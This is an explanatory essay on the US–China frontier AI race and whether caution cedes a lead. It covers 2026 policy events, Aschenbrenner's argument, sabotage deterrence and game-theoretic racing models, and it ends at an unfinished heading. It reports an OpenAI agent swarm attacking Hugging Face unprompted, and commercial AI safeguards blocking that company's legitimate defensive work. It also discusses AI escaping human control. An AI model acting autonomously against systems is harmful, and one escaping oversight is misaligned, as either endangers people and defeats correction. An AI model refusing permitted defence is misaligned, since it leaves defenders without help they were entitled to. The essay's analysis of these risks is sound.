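# Racing ahead in AI so that a rival cannot exploit a government's caution

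## The argument and what it assumes

While a government holds back a powerful AI model to check it for dangers, a rival state that keeps building can catch up. Some officials and investors conclude that the cautious country must build faster, so that its lead is long enough to cover the time these checks take. The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and in practice it concerns the United States and China.

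The argument took its present shape in the summer of 2026. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that in June the White House banned two advanced models from the American company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Chinese developers kept working. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close enough to the American models to alarm Washington. *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (Duncan) quotes the reaction of David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Donald Trump: "This is how you lose the AI race." When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that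 he also said winning would help address the risks.

Trump's remark leaves the purpose of a lead unclear. A country might build a lead so that it can use some of it for testing and repair. Or it might treat victory as the safety measure, in which case there is never a good moment to use any of the lead. The first argument is more careful, and it is the one set out here.

### Four premises

Racing means developing at the highest possible speed because a rival might get there first. To get from a rival's speed to the conclusion that one should race takes four premises:

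1. Caution costs time.
2. The rival will not slow down too, and will use that time.
3. Falling behind is worse than the added danger of speed.
4. Faster domestic development restores the lost margin at acceptable risk.

The belief that caution causes delay has already changed American policy. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the public can use it. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 made the review voluntary and capped it at 30 days. Nobody in this episode had to show how much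 delay a review would cause, or what exactly would stop while it ran.

The argument assumes that the rival will keep going, which is a guess about another government, though one with some support. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, saw no sign in July 2026 that Beijing wanted to slow down. Anthropic reasoned similarly about companies when it declined in June to pause alone, saying that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). But a rival that refuses to slow down may still set its pace partly by watching the leader, in which case American acceleration would lead China to accelerate too. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The rival also takes some precautions. Hajdari notes that Chinese models must pass government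 safety and content reviews before release, although the rules do not cover changes that developers make afterwards.

Whether falling behind is worse than hurrying depends on how dangerous each is, and no one has measured either danger. Theorists often express the danger of hurrying as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Amodei described a danger of this kind in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. A country can also lose a contest through an accident of its own making. Nonzero's 2023 essay *Fear not the Chinese bots* used this point to answer the hawks,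 arguing that America has lost if it plunges into chaos and China does not.

Many people who share the racers' worry about China dispute the claim that speed restores the margin. Amodei, for example, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet he argues for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. He would protect the lead with export controls, which limit what China can buy. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The racer therefore has to show that speed adds to the lead more safely than the alternatives do.

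The leader may not keep all the benefit of its speed, because knowledge also reaches the follower through publications, staff, products or theft, a process called diffusion. One channel is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. White House officials said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). If they are right, part of what American laboratories gain by hurrying appears in Chinese products some months later.

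An objection from the other side is that the budget is too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that achieving very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause and seek a deal with China, and return to slow development only if a deal proved impossible. The budget version of the argument is therefore plausible if a few months of testing would be enough, but not if the work takes a decade, even if the leader moves as fast as it can.

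### Release, access and development

In July, Sacks complained about bans on new data centres, state regulations, and proposals for federal agencies to approve frontier models in advance, grouping together measures that have different effects. A ban on data centres takes away computing power that a developer needs for its next model, whereas advance approval keeps a finished model from customers but lets the developer go on building in the meantime.

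A release decision determines whether, when and to whom a developer makes a finished model available. A developer can delay the public release or restrict who may use the model, and restrictions can last long after launch. Developers used to choose for themselves who got access. Anthropic, for instance, gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners for defensive security work. In July 2026 the Trump administration began to dictate which companies could use the newest models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Slowing development differs from both delaying release and restricting access because it postpones the creation of the next model.

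Delaying a model's release can leave the developer's research lead intact, because the developer keeps its staff and computers and can use the new model to help build its successor. That help may be large. In an internal survey of 130 employees that Quartz describes, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI assistance as without it. The figure is uncertain because employees were estimating their own output, but it shows why a rule about internal use could matter more than a rule about customers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes between compulsory waits that block outside use, use inside the company, or the training of later versions.

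Holding a model back still hurts its developer. The most obvious loss is revenue, which pays for the computers that train the next model, so a long enough delay in release eventually slows development too. Customers may also leave. Fortune (2026) reported that leading laboratories worry about slowing so much that buyers defect to a more capable competitor, and according to Asharq Al-Awsat, many companies already prefer Chinese models that are weaker but cheaper. Some of those are open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters. A business that has built its products on one has little reason to switch back when the American review ends.

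The harm to defenders is less obvious. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI tools against its attackers, the tools' safeguards hindered it, since a request for help with defence can look much like a request for help with an attack. The company turned to a Chinese model instead. A late release would do the same harm to a defender who needed the model that week, though the obstacle in this case was a restriction on use. Duncan points out that a lead in cybersecurity is valuable because it gives government and business time to harden their systems before such attacks become common. They can use that time much better if they have the model.

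Despite these drawbacks, delaying a model's release may also slow a rival down, a benefit that the racing argument tends to leave out. A rival cannot distil a model whose outputs it cannot obtain, and unless there is a theft or a leak, it learns little from a model that stays inside the company.

### A six-month lead and a 30-day review

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The lead is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Suppose it is six months, the low end of the six to nine that Sacks gave in June, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, judged that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks by late July. Suppose also that both sides move at the same speed, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader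 and releases each model as soon as it is ready. The leader would finish a new model every three months, and each one goes through a 30-day review, counted here as one month.

The American leader finishes its first model on January 1, and the Chinese follower will match it on July 1. A review delays the American model's release until the start of February, so the public gets it five months before the Chinese equivalent instead of six.

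The effect on the second model depends on whether the laboratory kept developing during the January review. If it did, the second model is ready on April 1, as planned, and the follower matches it on October 1. The internal lead is still six months and the lead in released models is still five. If development stopped for the review, the second model is ready on May 1, five months before the follower's, and after its own review it is released four months ahead. Each further review that stops development shortens both leads by another month.

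| Model | Internal lead, development continues | Released lead, development continues | Internal lead, development stops | Released lead, development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 5 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| Second | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Third | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| Sixth | 6 months | 5 months | 1 month | 0 months |

If a month-long review of each model runs alongside development, it shortens a six-month American lead in released models by one month in total, however many models are reviewed. If development stops during each review, the lead shrinks by another month with each model, and the sixth American model reaches the public on the day the follower finishes its equivalent. If the follower's own government also holds each model for a month, the lead in released models in the first case returns to six months.

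Catch-up time is the number of months a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. In the example it equals the lead, because both sides are assumed to move at the same speed. But a follower that can copy the leader's work usually progresses faster than the leader did. If it moved twice as fast, a six-month lead would give only three months of catch-up time, and each month of a full stop would use up two months of the lead.

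Actual rules can fall between the two cases. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Lifland modelled its effect and found that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Research continued during the delay, and the better methods it produces take effect once training resumes.

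Keeping each new model out of the company's own research causes a longer delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait of this kind would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. Researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind, and this limits the delay. Lifland gets similar results, but both estimates rest on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation. They do suggest that the length of a wait is a poor guide to how far it sets back superintelligence, since six weeks of one kind of wait causes a delay of days, while two months of another causes a delay of four months.

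### How "but China" became a standard reply

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces what followed. By 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was using this fear to argue against regulation. He told the Senate that year that restrictions on facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

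The reply became routine after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and people began to propose pauses and safety rules. In 2023 a Microsoft executive told a reporter that he did not "believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had, a remark that Nonzero quotes as typical of the time. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His firm then paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill whose main provision would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

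In January 2025 Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI oversight on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks, then in the White House, said R1 proved Trump right, because the old order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Biden's officials had feared China just as much, but responded by restricting the sale of advanced chips to slow it down.

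Transformer argues that the story served the companies that told it, some of which won large defence contracts while telling it. That is a reason to check the story's premises, but it doesn't prove them false. Sacks's own position had a gap by September 2026. He told the laboratories that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, "I support your decision to be responsible." Yet if every American laboratory took that advice, China would gain as much time as it would from a federal rule. If only one company slowed, China would gain less, because another American company is rarely more than a few months behind. So his objection to a federal rule that slows the whole industry has to be about who decides, since the delay is the same either way.

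## The strategic case for racing and the case against it

Sacks and Trump argued for racing mostly in slogans. Two years earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the argument at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not exist yet and would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. He expected AGI to take over AI research and improve itself so quickly that superintelligence would soon follow, a process that researchers call an intelligence explosion. He thought the first country to get through it would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival, with none able to catch up.

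### A long lead as a margin for safety

Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" during the intelligence explosion. He thinks the leading country may have to delay for six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of its computers to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A country can do this only if no rival is close behind. If it were two years ahead, it could stop, check its systems and decide what to do next, but if it were only two months ahead, it would keep going whatever the risk, because stopping could give its rival the first superintelligence. So he wants the United States to build up a lead early and give up part of it for safety when the danger is greatest.

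He would also use the lead to get a treaty. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse. If a few months' lead can settle the contest for good, either government could win by secretly starting a crash programme, and each would fear that the other had done so. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would have gained either side little.

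By Aschenbrenner's own standard, the United States lacks the lead his plan needs. Estimates from the summer of 2026 ranged from a few weeks to nine months, much closer to two months than to two years. He expected China to steal American methods or the trained models themselves, so his most urgent recommendation was for the laboratories to guard their secrets, not to move faster. He makes a good case for having a long lead, but his case for getting it through speed alone is much weaker.

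The American government embraced the race without the plan to use its lead for caution. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". According to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), the administration used the plan to compare the contest to the space race, predict that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards, and call for fewer barriers to innovation. The paper also quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who ordered AI into a range of military systems because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Neither Hegseth's ranking of these risks nor Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins includes a point at which the country would use its lead to be more cautious.

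### What a rival would gain

Hacking may be the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into power, since it needs no factories. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down the armed forces of a country that lacked superintelligence, even before they were in wide use. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. They add that AI could also improve cybersecurity, so a lead in attack is worth less against a country whose defenders have good models too.

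Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military stakes. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead would equal about 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal five years, and a two-month lead less than two, which are much more ordinary advantages. But Aschenbrenner also fears even a lead of months, because in a very fast intelligence explosion that might be all that separates human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

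Either way, a country has to turn ideas into weapons. Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that this takes minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, however well the country's AI scores on benchmarks. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of that work. He predicts that a couple of years' lead would let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them, using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and missile defences to stop whatever was left. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Nobody can test either prediction in advance, and a government that has to plan for the worst may act on Aschenbrenner's even if Fearon is right.

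The political fear is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner imagines a ruler who might never fall because robotic forces obey every order and AI watches every citizen for disloyalty. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked a Chinese lead above every other danger from AI. Rendall and colleagues grant that the fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly would give the same tools to whoever governs the United States.

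In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch make a case for racing that does not depend on superintelligence. They were responding to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. They argue that if China developed economically transformative AI first, its economy could pull away from America's, and that economic size eventually mattered more than better weapons in the Second World War. Even a gap that closed within a year could do lasting harm, because Xi Jinping, China's leader, might attack Taiwan if he believed that his country had drawn level only briefly and would soon fall back.

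Prasad and Welch call this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term they take from Nick Mulder of Cornell University. His examples fit a large American lead at least as well as a small Chinese one. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they thought their dependence on it would only grow. China would be in a similar position if it saw American AI pulling permanently ahead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Whether an American lead deters or provokes China may therefore depend on whether Beijing thinks it can accept the consequences.

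### A race without a finish line

Prasad and Welch describe AI as an indefinite race, like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. No single ship could win that race, so each side tried to avoid being behind at any given moment, and either could make up a loss later. Aschenbrenner describes a race that ends when one side gains a decisive strategic advantage. A government that expects the loser to stay behind permanently might accept serious dangers to avoid losing, but if losses are reversible, it is much harder to justify even a small risk of extinction to avoid a few months in second place. Prasad and Welch allow for this, since they favour extending the American lead unless fears about existential safety become overwhelming.

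Arbel and Tokson also think the race has no end, and they conclude that it is not worth running. They regard an American lead as useful in the same way as a lead in any major industry, and would weigh it against the risks, as regulators do with medicines and toxic chemicals. They doubt the lead would last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary advantage to cripple the other country permanently, by conquest or the threat of annihilation. They think officials who have this in mind should say so openly.

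If AI can improve itself, so that each advance makes the next one come sooner, a small lead might grow instead of closing. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could produce a lasting advantage, but they expect returns to diminish as chips, factories and electricity limit progress. Events since they wrote have gone partly against them. In September Amodei said progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. But faster progress across the industry does not necessarily widen the gap between countries, since a follower's models can also help build their successors. A leader would pull away only if its models' advantage at this work outweighed what the follower gained by copying.

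### The footrace and the option to cancel it

After DeepSeek's reasoning model alarmed Washington in early 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asked readers to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run. Two people who start level should cancel the race if they can agree to. Suppose, to use an invented number, that losing is nine times as bad as winning is good. Racing then beats cancelling only for a runner with more than a 90 percent chance of winning, and two level runners cannot both have that. Goldstein and Salib therefore conclude, contrary to Sacks, that the U.S. has more reason to avoid a race when a Chinese model catches up.

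Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that a bigger lead in AI may bring disproportionately bigger rewards, unlike in a footrace, where the margin of victory doesn't matter. A country whose model is 5 percent better than its rival's might gain an extra 5 percent of the world's output, while one whose model is 10 percent better might gain 20 percent. They reply that, if rewards grow this way, a country benefits most from pushing ahead when it already has a large lead. Level rivals gain the least from each step, and each can cancel the other's gain by matching it. This reply is incomplete, because a country may accept small early rewards in order to reach the larger ones, and China might be unable to match every American step while it has fewer advanced chips.

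Goldstein and Salib admit that if winning and losing were the only possibilities, a country should race as fast as it can. The case for racing therefore depends on whether the two countries can call off the race, and Aschenbrenner thinks they can't. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory at the frontier, with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two countries would have equal control, split the tax revenue from its profits equally, and receive the most powerful models at the same time. Each would only need to be confident that the other was not secretly building something better. They think this is feasible because the best systems require large, conspicuous industrial plants.

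That condition may not hold for long. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Even the near-term tools are immature. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) call the science of verification nascent and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. This supports Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty today, but it is also a reason to fund verification, which would reduce either country's lead very little.

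### How a race can defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that would motivate a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the country in second place has a strong reason to stop the leader, if necessary by attacking its data centres. An AI powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state is also very dangerous if its makers lose control of it, and racing tempts them to relax their safeguards. A government that keeps control of it gains the same means of repression that supporters of racing fear China would acquire. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a smaller advantage can avoid these conclusions, but also has less reason to worry about coming second.

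This is a strong argument against both countries racing, but a weaker one for a single country holding back when its rival will race regardless. If the United States stood aside, China could still gain the advantage, and the same AI could escape Chinese control. Aschenbrenner acknowledges most of this danger. He expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous", and wants a two-year lead partly so that China will see resistance as pointless and make a deal. But his deal comes only once the United States is sure to win, which is also when China, until it accepts, has the most reason to attack.

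Rendall and colleagues sort the dangers of racing into three: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already set out much of this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Both also co-wrote the later paper with Rendall, so the two works are closer to one argument than to two independent ones. On the first danger, Rendall and colleagues note that at most one country can win, and that it may not be the United States.

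Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes war more likely, partly because tests of AI capability are imprecise. Satellites can photograph missiles, but rivals have no similarly reliable way to compare their AI, so each side may overestimate its chances and go to war expecting to win. A race would also speed up military automation, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. The researchers acknowledge, however, that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case nobody will start a war to prevent it, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

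Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger. Racing shortens the time available for alignment research and diverts money and talent from it. It also encourages secrecy, so each country learns less from the other's failures. The least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone, since one system that escapes control could be enough. Supporters of racing can reply that this is why the more careful country should be in front. Rendall and colleagues answer that a careful country can give its safety methods away, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly shared with the Soviet Union the technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also doubt that the present administration would use its lead to work on alignment. There is some evidence against that doubt, as Amodei credits a White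 House accord on superintelligence with recommending steps similar to his own plan for independent evaluators inside AI companies.

The security dilemma is worse for AI than for many weapons, because a stronger model that a government wants for defending its networks can also attack a rival's, and the rival cannot tell from the model which use its owner intends. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create one, because Beijing takes every American investment made in the name of winning as evidence of hostile intent, and Americans then take each Chinese response as proof that the race was real all along. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China has been trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warn that American racing could change that. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort whatever Washington did, once its leaders understood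 what AGI would mean for national power. American restraint would not prevent that effort if Aschenbrenner is right, but if the others are right, American racing would speed China up and may not widen the lead at all.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

If a state close to dominance can expect an attack, perhaps the expectation alone is enough to hold it back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a deterrence theory on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works in steps:

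- A state watches its rival's AI projects and sees one that threatens to give the rival dominance.
- It sabotages the project, for instance by a cyberattack on the computers that train the model, or in the extreme case by bombing the data centre.
- Because each state knows that the other can do this, neither makes an open bid for dominance.

The theory matters for a cautious government because it implies a limit on how much a rival can gain from that caution. If China used an American pause to get close to superintelligence, the United States could disrupt the Chinese project instead of having to outrun it. An American sprint would be pointless for the same reason, since China could disrupt the American project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare racing to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if lagging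 behind seemed unacceptable.

The main criticism is that the threat of sabotage may not be believable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against the strategy in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues, who cite them, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to end a large programme. Bombing would be more likely to succeed, but it would risk nuclear war because the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. The difficulty of measuring AI, which makes miscalculation likely, also makes it hard to know when to act. A government that sabotages too early risks a war over what might have been an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits for certainty, the rival's AI may already be able to defend itself.

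Rendall and colleagues still do not rule out sabotage. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might take a similar risk if a Chinese intelligence explosion were clearly under way. The threat of sabotage therefore probably offers some protection against an obvious, late bid for dominance, but much less against a rival that gains a few months while American regulators test a model. A government could reasonably worry less about being cautious because of this threat, but it would be unwise to base its whole policy on it.

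### Amodei's answer to the objection about China

In his September essay, Amodei proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators employee-level access, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where current law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not come in that order, and he committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators immediately.

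Bauschard reports that Amodei argues that if China does not slow down, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which he thinks would be dangerous for two reasons. Chinese developers would run alignment risks that he says American companies are carefully preventing. If the Chinese developers avoided an accident, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

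Bauschard unfairly accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will stay obedient in Chinese hands. The passage he quotes covers both cases. He makes a stronger point when he asks what a "lead" means, because one country could have the best model for mathematics or hacking while the other has more robots and uses AI in more factories. A government that wants to use up its lead has to know which lead it is measuring. For Amodei's purpose, that is the lead in capabilities that would let one side overpower the other.

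Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. But if he may slow down only by the size of the lead, he has nine months at most by the summer's estimates. Using the whole lead would also leave the two countries level, which Aschenbrenner considers the most dangerous position. The six-week delay that Anthropic later announced fits within most of these estimates. The rest of the year or two has to come from an agreement with China or a longer lead.

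Anthropic relies on export controls to lengthen the lead. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the company calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in it, which they mainly need to avoid squandering. Unlike racing, export controls can add months to the lead without taking any away from safety work. But restrictions meant to keep China permanently behind will not make Beijing more willing to coordinate. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", which Leicht and Singer attribute partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment. They think Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

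Supporters of racing were not persuaded. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in a reply titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If the limit works as Amodei intends, the slowdown would give up no more than the current lead over China. But nobody knows the size of that lead to within a few months, so a country that tried to give up exactly the right amount could easily give up too much.

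Many safety measures would delay development far less than pacing would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would shift the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. The estimate excludes a full halt, which most people who discuss one want only if both countries stop. If the estimate is even roughly right, the United States can adopt ordinary safety rules without racing to make up for the delay, and it faces a hard choice only about whether to slow development itself.

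### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes would shrink if people knew more about the size of the lead, how fast China could close it, and how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks a year or two of safety work would achieve a great deal, while Lifland expects it to take many years. The chance of losing control is also a factual question. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI's pursuit of power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Whether Beijing would race regardless or keep to an agreement is another factual question, though a difficult one.

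Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose two officials agree that racing would cut the chance of lasting Chinese dominance from 40 percent to 20 percent and raise the chance of losing control of AI from 5 percent to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the two disasters can't both happen. An official who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should race, because the total chance of disaster falls from 45 percent to 30 percent. One who thinks losing control would be ten times worse should refuse, because the extra 5 points of that risk are as bad as 50 points of risk of Chinese dominance, and racing removes only 20. Under these numbers, racing is the better choice only if losing control is less than four times as bad as Chinese dominance.

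That tipping point depends on how much racing changes each risk. If diffusion gave China most of the benefit of American speed, racing might lower the chance of Chinese dominance by only 5 points, and anyone who thought losing control was even slightly worse than Chinese dominance should refuse to race. If the leader reliably used its lead to work on safety, racing might raise the chance of losing control by only 1 point, and the official should refuse only if losing control seemed more than 20 times as bad.

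How much worse a loss of control would be than a Chinese victory depends on people's values. Those who put freedom above survival may rank life under a permanent dictatorship close to extinction, as the slogan "Better dead than Red" implies. Others would accept a long period of Chinese dominance if later generations might still be able to end it. People may also disagree about whose losses count. A government that thinks only of its own citizens can weigh the gains of winning against the danger to them. But a loss of control would kill or disempower people everywhere, including in countries that had no say in the race and would have gained little from an American victory.

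## Models in which rivals trade safety for speed

How much racing raises the risk of losing control depends partly on how the rivals respond to each other. Game theorists study this with simplified models in which each player does what serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another set of choices. If two rivals both cut corners on safety, neither may gain by stopping alone, even though both would gain by stopping together.

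### A lead as a safety budget

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; journal version 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

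Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has capability 1.5, the follower has 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. The follower loses nothing by taking risks, so it takes no precautions and scores 1.1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which lowers its score to 1.1, because it would lose with any more safety. At that level, the leader wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

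If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. The follower now stops cutting safety at a level of 0.4, where winning is worth 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because it gives the follower an 80 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's argument, because the leader uses its whole lead for safety and a longer lead makes everyone safer. But capability is fixed in this model, so a team can go faster only by being less careful. The model supports having a lead but does not explain how to get one.

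Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide each team's capability, anywhere from 0 to some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
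| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' is reluctant to give up safety for an uncertain gain. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, but the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners when they are close in capability.

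But public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent when everything is public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability.

### Uncertainty about the rival

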